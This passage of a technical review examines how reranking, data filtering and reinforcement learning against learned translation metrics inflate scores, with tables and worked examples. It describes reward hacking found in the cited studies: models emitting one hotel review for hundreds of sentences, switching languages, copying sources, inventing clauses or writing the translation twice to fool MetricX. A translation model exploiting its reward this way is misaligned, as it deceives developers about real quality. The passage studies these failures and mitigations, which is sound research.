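| Chosen by | COMET-22 | BLEURT | COMET-Kiwi | MetricX error | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
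| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Choosing translations by their COMET-22 scores raised the system's COMET-22 score by 1.16 points. Pombal and colleagues note that a difference of more than one point would ordinarily mean that people prefer the better-scoring system over 90% of the time, but they consider that figure too high for reranked output. BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21, and chrF also fell.

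COMET-22 and BLEURT were the most closely correlated learned metrics in the study. From English into Chinese, each fell slightly when the other was used to choose the translations. Shared error alone should have raised both scores, as happened in the other three directions (English–German, German–English and Chinese–English). But chrF fell more from English into Chinese than in any other direction, by 3.5 points with COMET-22 and 4.3 with BLEURT, so the loss of overlap with the reference may have outweighed the shared error.

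Comparing individual segments helps separate the two effects. Pombal and colleagues first replaced Tower-v2-7B with the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model, an improvement unrelated to metrics. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. When they then compared COMET reranking with greedy decoding, the two metrics still agreed on about 63% of segments, but COMET rose and chrF dropped on about 33%. Those segments account for most of the disagreement between the average scores.

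Reranking also shifted the relation between the two metrics, so that a segment whose chrF score had not changed could be expected to gain almost two COMET points. Reranking with BLEURT produced a similar but smaller shift. COMET's average did not rise, but it was higher than expected from the fall in chrF. A COMET-22 score that stays level after reranking with a related metric may therefore still be inflated.

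Comparing COMET with chrF can't show which of them is wrong, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the analysis with human scores from the 2024 translation contest. The reranked system was Tower-v2-70B with COMET MBR decoding, and GPT-4 was the system without reranking. They compared each with four systems that had not used COMET. For the same difference in human scores, the difference in COMET was larger for the reranked system than for GPT-4. In the contest, automatic metrics had ranked the reranked system first for all 11 language pairs, but the human raters had not.

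Language models that grade translations can have the same problem. For Chinese–English, Pombal and colleagues tested Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade many kinds of text, and InstructScore, which explains the errors it finds in a translation. When Prometheus 2 chose the translations, its own score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. When InstructScore chose, its own score improved from −6.07 to −4.86, and COMET and chrF again fell. Each judge also scored the other's choices slightly higher than the greedy translations, so a second language model is not automatically an independent check on the first.

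### Filtering distorts scores less, but not always

Pombal and colleagues trained versions of Gemma-2B, a small language model, on filtered data. Each version learned from 80,000 sentence pairs, selected from a pool of 10 million either at random or with one of three QE metrics. The three metrics led to very different selections. Of all the pairs selected with either of any two metrics, at most about 3% were selected with both.

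For English–Chinese, the model trained on data selected with COMET-Kiwi scored 5.2 points higher on COMET-Kiwi than the model trained on randomly selected data, 2.5 higher on COMET-22 and 2.2 higher on chrF. Unlike in the reranking experiments, scores on the n-gram metrics also improved. Random web data includes many bad translations, and almost any reasonable metric can remove the worst of them, so selection can improve real quality a lot before the metric's peculiarities matter much.

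The English–German model trained on xCOMET's selection is an exception:

| Score | Random selection | Selection by xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET without reference | 61.23 | 63.00 |
| xCOMET with reference | 62.34 | 64.91 |
| BLEURT | 53.61 | 53.97 |
| COMET-22 | 69.34 | 65.46 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 65.76 | 59.18 |
| chrF | 50.75 | 39.61 |

The reference-based version of xCOMET and BLEURT would both have suggested that this model had clearly improved, but its COMET-22, COMET-Kiwi and chrF scores all fell sharply. No human rated these translations, but an 11-point fall in chrF is hard to attribute to wording alone when two learned metrics also fell. xCOMET and COMET-Kiwi both come from Unbabel, so the result also shows that metrics from one developer can give conflicting results for a bad system.

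### Experiments in which raters preferred reranked translations

Earlier studies reached more favourable conclusions about reranking with a single metric. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, were the first to use learned metrics for MBR decoding in translation. They sampled 1,000 candidates per sentence from a conventional translation network. The baseline was beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and returns the most probable complete one it finds. Nine professional translators rated the output with MQM. The English–German results were:

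| Translation | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF | MQM errors (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 71.6 | 34.3 | 62.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 70.5 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 71.4 | 34.2 | 64.1 | 2.139 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 79.0 | 25.4 | 57.7 | 1.661 |
| Human translation | 75.6 | 31.5 | 60.9 | 0.388 |

Reranking with BLEURT reduced the error score by 18%, a statistically significant improvement, even though BLEU fell by almost nine points. A developer who relied on BLEU or chrF would have rejected the better system.

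The BLEURT scores were still inflated. The reranked translations scored 79.0 and the human translation 75.6, although the raters gave the reranked translations more than four times as many error points as the human one. Reranking can therefore improve translations and also make the metric overstate the improvement, as the worked model predicts for moderate optimisation.

From German into English, beam search already had an MQM score of only 0.345, slightly better than the human translation's 0.447. BLEURT reranking lowered it to 0.272, but the difference was not significant, even though the BLEURT score still rose by three points.

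*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas et al., 2022) compared many ways of generating and choosing candidate translations on four datasets with two classes of model. Reranking and MBR decoding consistently beat searching for the most probable translation, according to COMET, BLEURT and human assessments. Pombal and colleagues also cite the paper as evidence that a metric agrees less well with human raters once systems have used it for reranking.

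A more recent test used general language models. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, sampled up to 1,024 translations per sentence from five sizes of Qwen2.5 and kept the one with the highest COMET-Kiwi-22 score. For English–Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments for each model size with the ESA procedure:

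| Model size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.2 |

Raters gave the reranked output higher average scores at every model size. The largest gains are too big to plausibly be noise, but 50 segments is a small sample. The 7-billion-parameter model scored below the 3-billion one before reranking, which suggests that differences of a few points in this table aren't reliable. The gain for the 72-billion model may therefore be considerably smaller or larger than 5.2 points.

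### Why the human results differ

The studies used different baselines. Tan and colleagues compared reranking with one random sample, drawn at a setting that lets the model use fairly improbable words. Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding, which avoids most of the mistakes that come from an unlucky draw. When reranking replaces a random sample, part of the gain comes from avoiding those mistakes, and greedy decoding would have achieved that part with far less computation.

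Pombal and colleagues' results indicate how large this advantage of greedy decoding can be. Even when they used BLEU to choose among 20 sampled English–Chinese candidates, the chosen translations scored 44.34 BLEU, slightly less than the 44.46 of greedy decoding.

The worked model can show what this does to a human evaluation. Suppose that a greedy translation is better than the average sample by 1.4 points of true quality and that the metric neither overrates nor underrates it (the 1.4 is invented). Choosing the best of 20 with one metric then gives these results:

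| Compared with | Rise in the metric | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| An average sample | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.24 | −0.08 |

Choosing translations by their average score across many metrics from the family would raise quality by 0.13 over greedy decoding. The same reranking method could thus do well with raters in a study like Tan and colleagues' and fail in one like Kovacs and colleagues', while an ensemble succeeded in both. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has run the two comparisons on the same translations with the same raters.

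Reranking also tends to help more when the original system is weaker. In the 2022 experiments, it reduced errors significantly for English–German, where there were many, but not for German–English, where there were few. In the English–Japanese ratings, the two smallest models gained the most. In the worked model, choosing among nearly equal candidates mostly selects for the metric's errors. That may also have happened with Gemini, whose translations are probably much better than those of a conventional network from 2022.

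A weak system's automatic scores can show the opposite pattern. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) used M2M100, an older translation model with 418 million parameters, for English–German. MBR decoding with COMET over 256 candidates raised COMET by 8.0 points, COMET-Kiwi by 4.9, BLEURT by 3.3 and chrF by 0.5, while BLEU fell by 0.5. With the much stronger Tower-v2-7B, COMET reranking for the same language pair raised COMET by 1.3 but lowered chrF by 1.3 and BLEU by 2.6. The test sets and baselines differ, but the results are consistent with a weak system making so many real mistakes that correcting them largely preserves its overlap with the reference. Without human ratings, it is impossible to say how much of the 8.0-point rise in COMET reflects better translations.

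Even within one system, some sentences gain much more from reranking than others. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, sampled 1,024 translations per sentence from four language models. For one model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their total gain with 128 candidates, and the rest were still improving. The total gain was largest where the model was least certain which word to produce next. For that model, the correlation between this uncertainty and the gain was 0.69 when COMET-22 both selected and scored the translations, but 0.43 when COMET-Kiwi selected them and COMET-22 scored them. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues warn that the higher figure may partly reflect metric interference.

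The number of candidates may also contribute, although its effect depends on the method. As Tan and colleagues increased the number from 1 to 1,024, the learned metrics kept rising, while BLEU and chrF++ peaked at about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. For English–Chinese with the 3-billion model, 44% of xCOMET's total gain came after the eighth candidate, compared with only 17% for Remedy, a metric that learns from people's preferences between translations. xCOMET is more closely related to COMET-Kiwi, which chose the translations, so part of its late rise probably reflects errors the two metrics share. Raters saw only the outputs for 1 and 1,024 candidates, so it isn't known whether quality also stopped improving well before 1,024.

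With MBR decoding, extra candidates also help because they serve as references for one another. When Pombal and colleagues increased the number of English–Chinese candidates from 20 to 50 in COMET reranking, the COMET score rose from 88.38 to 88.72 and chrF recovered slightly, from 39.75 to 40.35. Soetedjo and colleagues separated the two roles by keeping 256 candidates and changing only how many of them served as references. Going from 4 to 256 references raised every metric they measured, including BLEU and chrF. A larger pool therefore makes the comparison among candidates more reliable, although it also gives the metric more chances to pick an overrated translation.

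### What a fall in chrF++ means

A fall in chrF++ after reranking can come from different wording, worse translation, or both. The 2022 ratings roughly indicate how far wording alone can lower the score. For English–German, the professional human translation scored 1.6 chrF points below beam search but had less than a fifth as many errors. For German–English, the human translation scored 3.5 points below beam search and had a similar number of errors.

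N-gram metrics favour greedy decoding and beam search because these methods produce common wording, which is more likely to appear in a reference. The English–German translations chosen using BLEURT were much less probable under the translation model than those from beam search, and the human translation was even less probable. Replacing beam search with almost any method that produces more varied wording will lower BLEU and chrF somewhat, even if quality doesn't change. Tan and colleagues saw no such fall for English–Chinese, probably because they compared reranked output with random samples, whose wording was already varied.

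The 7.3-point fall in chrF with MetricX is larger than any of these differences, and raters detected no improvement. The translations may not have become worse, since raters would also find no gain if the new ones were equally good but worded very differently. The ensemble improved these translations without departing so far from the reference. Still, comparing the translations chosen with BLEURT in 2022 and those chosen with MetricX for Gemini reveals no obvious chrF threshold between a harmless fall and a harmful one.

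The 2024 contest also shows that chrF alone is a poor way to compare reranked systems. Pombal and colleagues took every pair of systems that included Tower-v2 with COMET reranking and measured how closely each metric's rankings, and the confidence in them, matched those of the human raters, with 1 as perfect agreement. COMET-22, which was used to choose Tower's translations, reached 0.83, about the same as xCOMET and MetricX, while chrF reached only 0.60. Against the strongest competitors (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), COMET-22 reached 0.68 and chrF 0.46, though these figures are less certain because they come from at most three pairs per language. The results still show that a metric with inflated scores can rank systems better than an independent one if the inflation is smaller than the real differences between the systems or the independent metric penalises the reranked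 system too heavily.

In English–Icelandic, only BLEU and chrF++ correctly showed that reranking was making the translations worse. Qwen2.5 handles Icelandic poorly, and its samples sometimes drifted into Chinese. As Tan and colleagues increased the number of candidates, chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest, while all the learned metrics rose. For one sentence about prison oversight, a single random sample from the model was garbled Icelandic and had a COMET-Kiwi score of 0.30. The best of 1,024 samples was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80. Even the learned metrics that had access to an Icelandic reference failed to detect the problem.

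## What reinforcement learning does to a learned reward

When Tan and colleagues sampled Icelandic translations from Qwen2.5, some samples drifted into Chinese, and reranking with COMET-Kiwi picked one of those. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the model, so an output the model almost never produced can become its usual one.

### Why training goes further than reranking

Suppose one in a million of a system's outputs for a given source text exploits a flaw in the metric and scores 0.2 higher than all the others. Reranking 100 candidates finds such an output about once in 10,000 attempts, so the average score barely changes.

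Training that reaches the ideal trade-off described by Monteiro Paes and colleagues multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(*reward*/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.01, the flawed output's probability relative to the others rises by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and it makes up 99.8% of what the trained system produces. If λ is 0.05, the factor is 55 and the output stays rare.

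Real training falls short of this ideal, partly because it can only reinforce outputs that it samples. But a run may sample millions of translations, so even very rare outputs appear occasionally. Training also changes weights that the system uses for every sentence, so an output that scored well for one source can become more likely for unrelated sources. Reranking doesn't have this effect because it treats each sentence separately.

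### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case. Yan and colleagues started from conventional translation networks and trained them with each of six metrics in turn, tracking the scores on all the others. They used minimum risk training, an older method than GRPO. For each source, the system produces 12 candidate translations, the metric scores them, and the update raises their probability-weighted average score.

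When an English–German system was trained with BLEURT as the reward, its BLEURT score rose by 15% and its BLEU score fell to zero. The system produced the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differed by one capital letter for another 386. The text praises a hotel's location and staff and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). BLEURT gave it 0.83 when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.90 when the reference was the single letter "a".

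Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the system's original training data, which probably made sentences like those in the reviews easy for it to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's own training data also contributed to the high scores.

Reranking with BLEURT had reduced errors for the same language pair in the experiment by Freitag and colleagues. A flaw that favours hotel reviews does no harm in reranking, because a system translating news is very unlikely to produce a hotel review as a candidate.

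The table shows how the English–German scores changed with four of the rewards. UniTE is another learned metric built on XLM-R. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | +4.0% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% | −409% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% | +10% |
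| UniTE | −39% | −15% | −2% | −4% | +22% |

Any of the other metrics would have revealed the collapse when training on BLEURT. When training on COMET, UniTE, which uses the same pretrained network, rose almost as much as COMET, while BLEU fell by 15%. Without human ratings, it is impossible to say whether that system improved. A shared network does not always inflate the other metric's score, since training on UniTE slightly lowered COMET.

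Early in the BLEURT training, before the collapse, COMET and UniTE rose along with BLEURT, while BLEU and BERTScore fell. A developer who looked only at learned metrics would have had no warning at that stage. The fall in BLEU was a warning, but it looked much like the fall that accompanied real improvement in the reranking experiment.

The direction of translation also mattered. Training on BLEURT caused no collapse in the three directions into English, where COMET and UniTE scores rose. A metric can therefore be a usable reward for one language pair and fail completely for another.

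### Wrong languages, copied sources and invented clauses

A QE reward is easier to exploit because it has no reference to compare the output with. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used the reference-free version of MetricX-24 as the reward to train systems for about 100 languages, many with few existing translations to learn from. They found several kinds of bad output that the metric scored well.

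The system was supposed to translate into Chinese an English source saying that USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee both wanted to make the sport safe. MetricX gave a Korean translation an error score of only 2.36 out of 25, and an English paraphrase 3.08. The best score, 2.05, went to a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety. MetricX could also give a perfect score to an exact copy of the source.

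The smallest model tested, with half a billion parameters, learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can also take a reference translation in the same input as the source and the translation, so the second copy looked like a reference that matched perfectly. This model repeated its translation in every case, but the larger models did not.

Liu and colleagues developed a method called WALAR, which adds two checks to the MetricX reward. The first uses GlotLID, a program that identifies more than 1,600 languages. Output in the wrong language gets −25, the worst possible reward. Otherwise the reward is

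*reward* = −*MetricX error* + 20 × *word alignment score*

For the second check, an embedding model pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, and recall is the number of pairs divided by the length of the source. The word alignment score is their harmonic mean.

Suppose a source has ten words and a ten-word translation matches nine of them. Precision and recall are both 0.9, so the translation earns 18 points for alignment. If the system adds a clause of five unmatched words, precision falls to 0.6, the score falls to 0.72, and the translation earns only 14.4 points. An omission lowers recall in the same way.

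A system could raise this score by leaving some words untranslated, because copied source words would align perfectly. Another program, MaskLID, removes words in other languages before the alignment to prevent this.

The next table shows how each part of the reward affected LLaMAX, an open multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. The spBLEU and xCOMET scores are for translations out of a set of representative languages. Both metrics used reference translations, and Liu and colleagues gave wrong-language output the lowest possible xCOMET score.

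| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.67% | 83 |
| MetricX alone | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.43% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 3.96% | 79 |
| Full WALAR reward | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.44% | 65 |

When MetricX was the only reward, more than nine in ten outputs were in the wrong language. Adding a language check fixed this, but the new system scored five points higher than the original on xCOMET and three points lower on spBLEU. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in spBLEU to added content. The average lengths only partly support this explanation. The references averaged 62 tokens, and the original model's translations were even longer than the new system's. Adding word alignment raised spBLEU by almost six points and slightly lowered xCOMET, so the version without it would have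 looked better on xCOMET alone.

The best weight for word alignment also depended on the metric. On the validation data, the MetricX score was best with a weight of 0, xCOMET with 5 and spBLEU with 20. They chose 20 because they reasoned that training on a learned metric can inflate other learned metrics, and that spBLEU is more reliable for languages with little data. With a weight of 25, all three scores got worse, so weighting alignment too heavily can also do harm.

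### How far WALAR's own evaluation is independent

Liu and colleagues tested WALAR on 1,414 language directions. They also made a comparison system without reinforcement learning by sampling 32 translations per source, keeping the one with the highest WALAR reward and fine-tuning LLaMAX on those. The averages were:

| LLaMAX | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.27 | 64.97 | 7.42 |
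| Fine-tuned on the best of 32 | 18.82 | 67.27 | 6.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.49 | 71.34 | 5.40 |

The gain from reinforcement learning was 1.4 times the gain from fine-tuning when measured by spBLEU, but 2.8 times when measured by either xCOMET or MetricX. This would be expected if reinforcement learning inflated the learned metrics more than selection did. The difference could also arise because the metrics have different scales and the learned ones covered fewer of the languages.

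MetricX was both the training reward and one of the evaluation metrics. It used a reference translation only in evaluation, but it was the same network, so its higher scores are weak evidence of better translation. xCOMET is not fully independent of MetricX, because both were trained on WMT ratings. GlotLID determined the penalty for wrong-language output in both training and evaluation. spBLEU also influenced training, because Liu and colleagues used it to choose the alignment weight and the language directions to train on. But picking one of six weights gives a system far less opportunity to exploit a metric than training on its scores does.

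Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model that was not used in the training, graded translations from 0 to 100 with a reference. The original LLaMAX averaged 57.25 and the trained version 67.03. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, native speakers preferred the trained version in 42% of cases and the original in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. LLaMAX almost certainly improved, although the human comparisons cover only two of the 1,414 directions and do not show how much of the rise in xCOMET was real.

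The results for another model, Qwen3-8B, are less clear. Its spBLEU for translation into English fell from 29.22 to 28.59, while xCOMET rose from 83.88 to 84.77 and the MetricX error fell from 6.18 to 5.84. Qwen3 was already good at translating into English, so it had fewer real errors to correct. Both spBLEU and xCOMET rose for translation into Swahili, where its spBLEU began at only 1.29.

The drop in scores for translation into English could reflect different wording or slightly worse translations. It may also be a side effect of training on other languages, because Liu and colleagues trained only on directions in which the original spBLEU was between 1 and 20. They reported Gemini scores and human preferences for LLaMAX but not for Qwen3, so there is no evidence beyond the n-gram and learned metrics to show which explanation is right.

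### When BLEU falls as the reward rises

Two other studies found a similar divergence in languages with plenty of data. *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) aimed to train models to reason at length only about difficult sentences. When the quality reward was COMET or COMET-Kiwi alone, the reward stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. The outputs included vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. The copying shows that BLEU did not fall only because good translations used different words from the references.

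In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the translation of video subtitles at the Chinese video company Bilibili. They trained a reward model to distinguish good translations by GPT-4o from weaker ones by Qwen2.5-7B, and it reached 99.5% accuracy. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The reward rose steadily, but the trained model began to add content missing from the subtitles. When GPT-4o graded the translations, the gap between the model's translations and GPT-4o's own first narrowed and then widened.

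The reward model had learned only from the original Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes. As training changed the translations, the reward model had to score text unlike any of its examples, and its accuracy on the original data was no longer a good measure of how well it scored the new text. Li and colleagues therefore retrained it on new translations after each round.

This helped but did not remove the problem. Between the second and third rounds, GPT-4o's average grade for the subtitles fell from 3.68 to 3.53, while the COMET-Kiwi score rose from 66.27 to 66.49. COMET-Kiwi was not part of the reward, yet its score did not show the decline in GPT-4o's grades. GPT-4o was not a neutral judge, because it had also written the translations used as good examples, but this would not obviously make it prefer the second round to the third.

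On English–Chinese news, COMET-Kiwi rose from 69.64 to 71.91 over the three rounds, while BLEU fell from 33.34 to 30.14. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model finding good translations that are worded differently. That is possible, but the subtitle results are a reason to doubt it.

### Rewards that drown each other out

Developers often combine several scores into one reward so that each can correct the others. A simple sum does not guarantee this. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that GRPO gives more influence to the score that varies more among the sampled translations. If two scores are uncorrelated and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the correlation between the first score and the advantage is

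σ₁ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

When the two scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The system therefore learns almost entirely from the second score, even though the reward contains both. MO-GRPO divides each score's deviation from the group mean by that score's standard deviation before adding the results, which makes both correlations 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Chinese, with BLEURT and a readability score as the rewards. These were the results:

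| Method | Output not in Chinese | BLEURT | GPT-4o-mini prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 0.69 | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 0.62 | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.71 | 71.7% |
| GRPO with a language penalty | 1.2% | 0.70 | 71.5% |

Training with GRPO exploited the readability score, which was high for simple text in any language. BLEURT fell as a result, but it had too little influence to prevent the exploitation. In a similar experiment with Japanese, one English output had an almost perfect readability score of 0.99 and a BLEURT score of 0.57.

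MO-GRPO reduced non-Chinese output to well below the original level. Adding a wrong-language penalty to ordinary GRPO reduced it further, and GPT-4o-mini chose the resulting translations about as often as it chose MO-GRPO's. MO-GRPO's rebalancing keeps one score from dominating, while the penalty targets one specific flaw, and combining the two also worked well. GPT-4o-mini was not part of the reward, but Ichihara and colleagues collected no human ratings.

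### Adding BLEU or chrF to a learned reward

A system cannot easily raise BLEU by switching language or adding an invented clause, so several groups have added an n-gram metric to a learned reward. This can improve training, but the n-gram metric is then no longer an independent check.

The worked model from earlier shows both effects. Suppose the system chooses the best of 20 candidates, first with the learned metric alone and then with the sum of the learned metric and an n-gram metric. The n-gram metric's error has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the learned metric's error.

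| Expected rise in | Learned metric as reward | Sum as reward |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.32 | 1.53 |
| A relative of the learned metric | 1.98 | 1.91 |
| The n-gram metric | 1.32 | 2.29 |

Training on the sum improves quality more and inflates the related learned metric less. But the n-gram metric, which measured the gain correctly before, now overstates it by half. Long training can distort the scores further, but the direction of these changes should stay the same.

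In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a reward of BLEU plus COMET stopped the divergence, and both scores rose together. This shows that the training raised the scores it rewarded, but it is not separate evidence of better translations. Their main measure of quality was the average of BLEU, COMET and COMET-Kiwi. The first two were in the reward, and the third is closely related to COMET. On this measure, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.27 across eight subject areas, compared with 66.24 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had not trained on that reward. Such a small lead cannot show that the smaller model translates as well as Gemini.

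Li and colleagues had their reward model predict BLEU without a reference and added the prediction to the reward. These are the scores for English–Chinese and for English–German, which was not part of the training:

| System | English–Chinese BLEU | English–Chinese COMET-Kiwi | English–German BLEU | English–German COMET-Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 31.50 | 65.41 | 27.23 | 71.53 |
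| Learned preference only, third round | 30.14 | 71.91 | 23.96 | 69.81 |
| With predicted BLEU, third round | 39.39 | 72.60 | 25.25 | 68.74 |

Adding predicted BLEU to the reward raised the English–Chinese BLEU score by more than nine points compared with the learned preference alone. COMET-Kiwi rose by only 0.7, but it is the better evidence because it was in neither reward. For English–German, training with either reward lowered both metrics. The benefit did not carry over to that language pair, so a developer should also test languages that were not part of the training.

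Metrics other than n-gram metrics can also stabilise a learned reward. Yan and colleagues combined BLEURT with BERTScore in one run and with COMET in another. The hotel reviews disappeared in both, and each test sentence appears to have received a different translation. With BLEURT and COMET as the reward, BLEU and BERTScore stayed about level while UniTE rose by about 14.5%. The second learned metric did not share the flaw that had caused the collapse, and BLEU could still serve as an outside check because it was not in the reward. WALAR also keeps BLEU out of the reward, using word alignment and language identification to prevent many of the failures that BLEU would have prevented.

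### When an n-gram metric is the reward

If a system instead trains on chrF or BLEU, its n-gram scores are likely to be inflated, and a learned metric such as COMET-22 or MetricX becomes the independent check.

An, Jungo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Before Translation*, trained three models to translate Swiss laws between German, French, Italian and English. They used GRPO with chrF as the reward, plus points for writing out some reasoning before the translation. They chose chrF partly because legal translation depends on exact terms, for which wording matters more than in most texts. The scores before and after training were:

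| Model | chrF | COMET | MetricX error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.53 → 54.64 | 77.05 → 79.47 | 5.13 → 4.95 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.76 → 56.02 | 77.99 → 81.52 | 4.66 → 4.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.73 → 57.32 | 82.49 → 83.08 | 3.70 → 3.32 |

All three models improved on both learned metrics, which is good evidence that they did more than exploit chrF. However, the chrF gain is a poor guide to how much they improved. The two Qwen models gained about the same on chrF, but the larger one's MetricX error fell three times as much. Gemma gained only 0.59 chrF points, yet its MetricX error fell twice as much as the smallest model's.

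An and colleagues also had a legal expert rate 240 translations from 1 to 10. The ratings' correlation with chrF, the training reward, was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their correlations with the two outside checks were also weak, at 0.24 for COMET and −0.13 for MetricX. A negative correlation is expected for MetricX because it counts errors. The correlations may be low partly because only one person rated the translations and because the translations covered many different sources and language pairs. GRPO needs the reward only to compare translations of the same source, which these correlations did not test.

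COMET-22 and chrF are not completely independent, since both use the reference translation. For a system trained on chrF, COMET-Kiwi should be a more independent check because it doesn't use the reference, although it is less accurate than COMET-22 in many languages. Comparing output length before and after training could also help, because both chrF and learned metrics can miss added text.

Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on software manuals, whose translations must preserve the XML tags that control headings, links and buttons. Their main reward, TreeSim, measures only how closely the arrangement of the tags matches the reference document's. A second reward, Node-chrF, calculates chrF separately for the text at each node and gives zero where the tags do not match.

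With TreeSim as the reward, the share of documents with exactly the right structure rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. BLEU on the text alone rose by 0.22, and COMET-22 changed by no more than 0.09 in any of the four language directions. Neither metric was part of the reward, so these results suggest that the model learned to handle the tags better without changing the translation itself much. COMET-22 is less reliable here than usual because it was trained on single sentences but used to score whole documents.

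Song and colleagues compared different rewards and found that training on BLEU raised BLEU the most, while training on exact structural matches raised the number of those matches the most. They conclude that the best way to raise a metric is to use it as the reward. Comparing rewards by their BLEU scores therefore favours the BLEU reward.

One person also compared 60 English–Japanese pages from the trained model with those from a model that had only received examples in its prompt. The trained model won 29 comparisons, lost 13 and tied 18. It had gone through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not measure how much reinforcement learning contributed.

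## How errors in the reference affect every reference-based metric

Song and colleagues checked their document-translation system with BLEU and COMET-22, which share no network or training ratings, but both metrics compared the output with the same reference translation. Most evaluations that report COMET-22, chrF++ and BLEU also use the same reference for all three, so agreement among them does not provide three separate confirmations.

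If the human translator left out a clause of the source, a system that learns from a QE reward to include it can score lower on BLEU, chrF++ and COMET-22 even though its translation has improved. The extra words have no match in the reference for BLEU and chrF++ to count, and they increase the difference between the translation and the reference that COMET-22 measures.

A reference is still a useful check on a QE reward because the reward never uses it, so the system cannot learn to exploit the reference's mistakes. In the worked model, errors in the references would add a further term, *R*, to all three scores but not to the reward. If *R* is unrelated to the choice of translation, it makes the measured gain less certain but, unlike the family's error *F*, does not inflate the average gain. Averaging the three metrics does not remove *R*. If the references resemble the new system's output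 more than the old one's, *R* raises all three scores together.

### How often references contain errors

WMT's MQM raters score the human references along with the systems, and *REBEAL* collects their results from 2022 to 2024. In the first two years, the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it ranked first in none of the three pairs, coming second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish, while the two English–German references came sixth and ninth of 19. The best system beat the best reference by only 0.13 to 0.43 MQM points, less than the penalty for a single minor error.

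Raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. Part of this range reflects how strict the raters were, since the pairs with the highest percentages also had the most errors marked in the machine translations. In the three data sets that count wrong names separately, they made up 3% to 15% of the errors in the references. Of the segments with a wrong name, 87% had only one.

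### Scoring translations against damaged references

*REBEAL* tested how metrics respond to such errors on 705 English texts. The references were machine translations into German, Chinese and Korean that people had corrected. It damaged these references in seven ways, then scored the same translation against the clean and the damaged version. A metric failed on a segment if the damaged reference gave the higher score. The table shows how often three of the metrics failed.

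| Damage to the reference | chrF | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Untranslated words from the source | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Translation into an unrelated language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| A neighbouring segment instead of the right one | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| A neighbouring segment added at the end | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | 6% | 7% | 4% |
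| Names replaced by other names | 98% | 27% | 23% |

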